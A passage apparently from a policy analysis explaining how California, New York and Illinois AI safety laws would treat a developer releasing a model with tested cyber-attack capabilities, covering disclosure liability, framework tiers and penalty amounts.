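In California the same finding would not require an incident report, because nobody has been hurt and no model has deceived its developer. When releasing the model, the developer would have to summarise its own assessment of the risk. If it had read the institute's results and still told the public that the model posed no serious cyber risk, the attorney general could sue it for making a materially misleading statement. The developer would have a defence if the statement was a reasonable mistake made in good faith.

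The attorney general could also sue if the developer broke its own framework, but a violation might be hard to prove. In OpenAI's framework for legal compliance, the second cyber tier covers automated attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, and the third covers novel attack strategies against "hardened" ones, given only a goal. Six successes in ten attempts could fit either tier. OpenAI decides by "holistic judgment", so the state would have to prove that the company had misapplied a standard that leaves it wide discretion. The maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, or 0.04 per cent of the $2.5 billion that the delay cost in the earlier example. Once their laws take effect, New York and Illinois could seek up to $3 million for later violations, or 0.12 per cent of that cost.

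None of the three acts would let a state order the developer to wait or to vet its users. A state that wanted either would have to find the power in another law, turn to the federal government or persuade the company.
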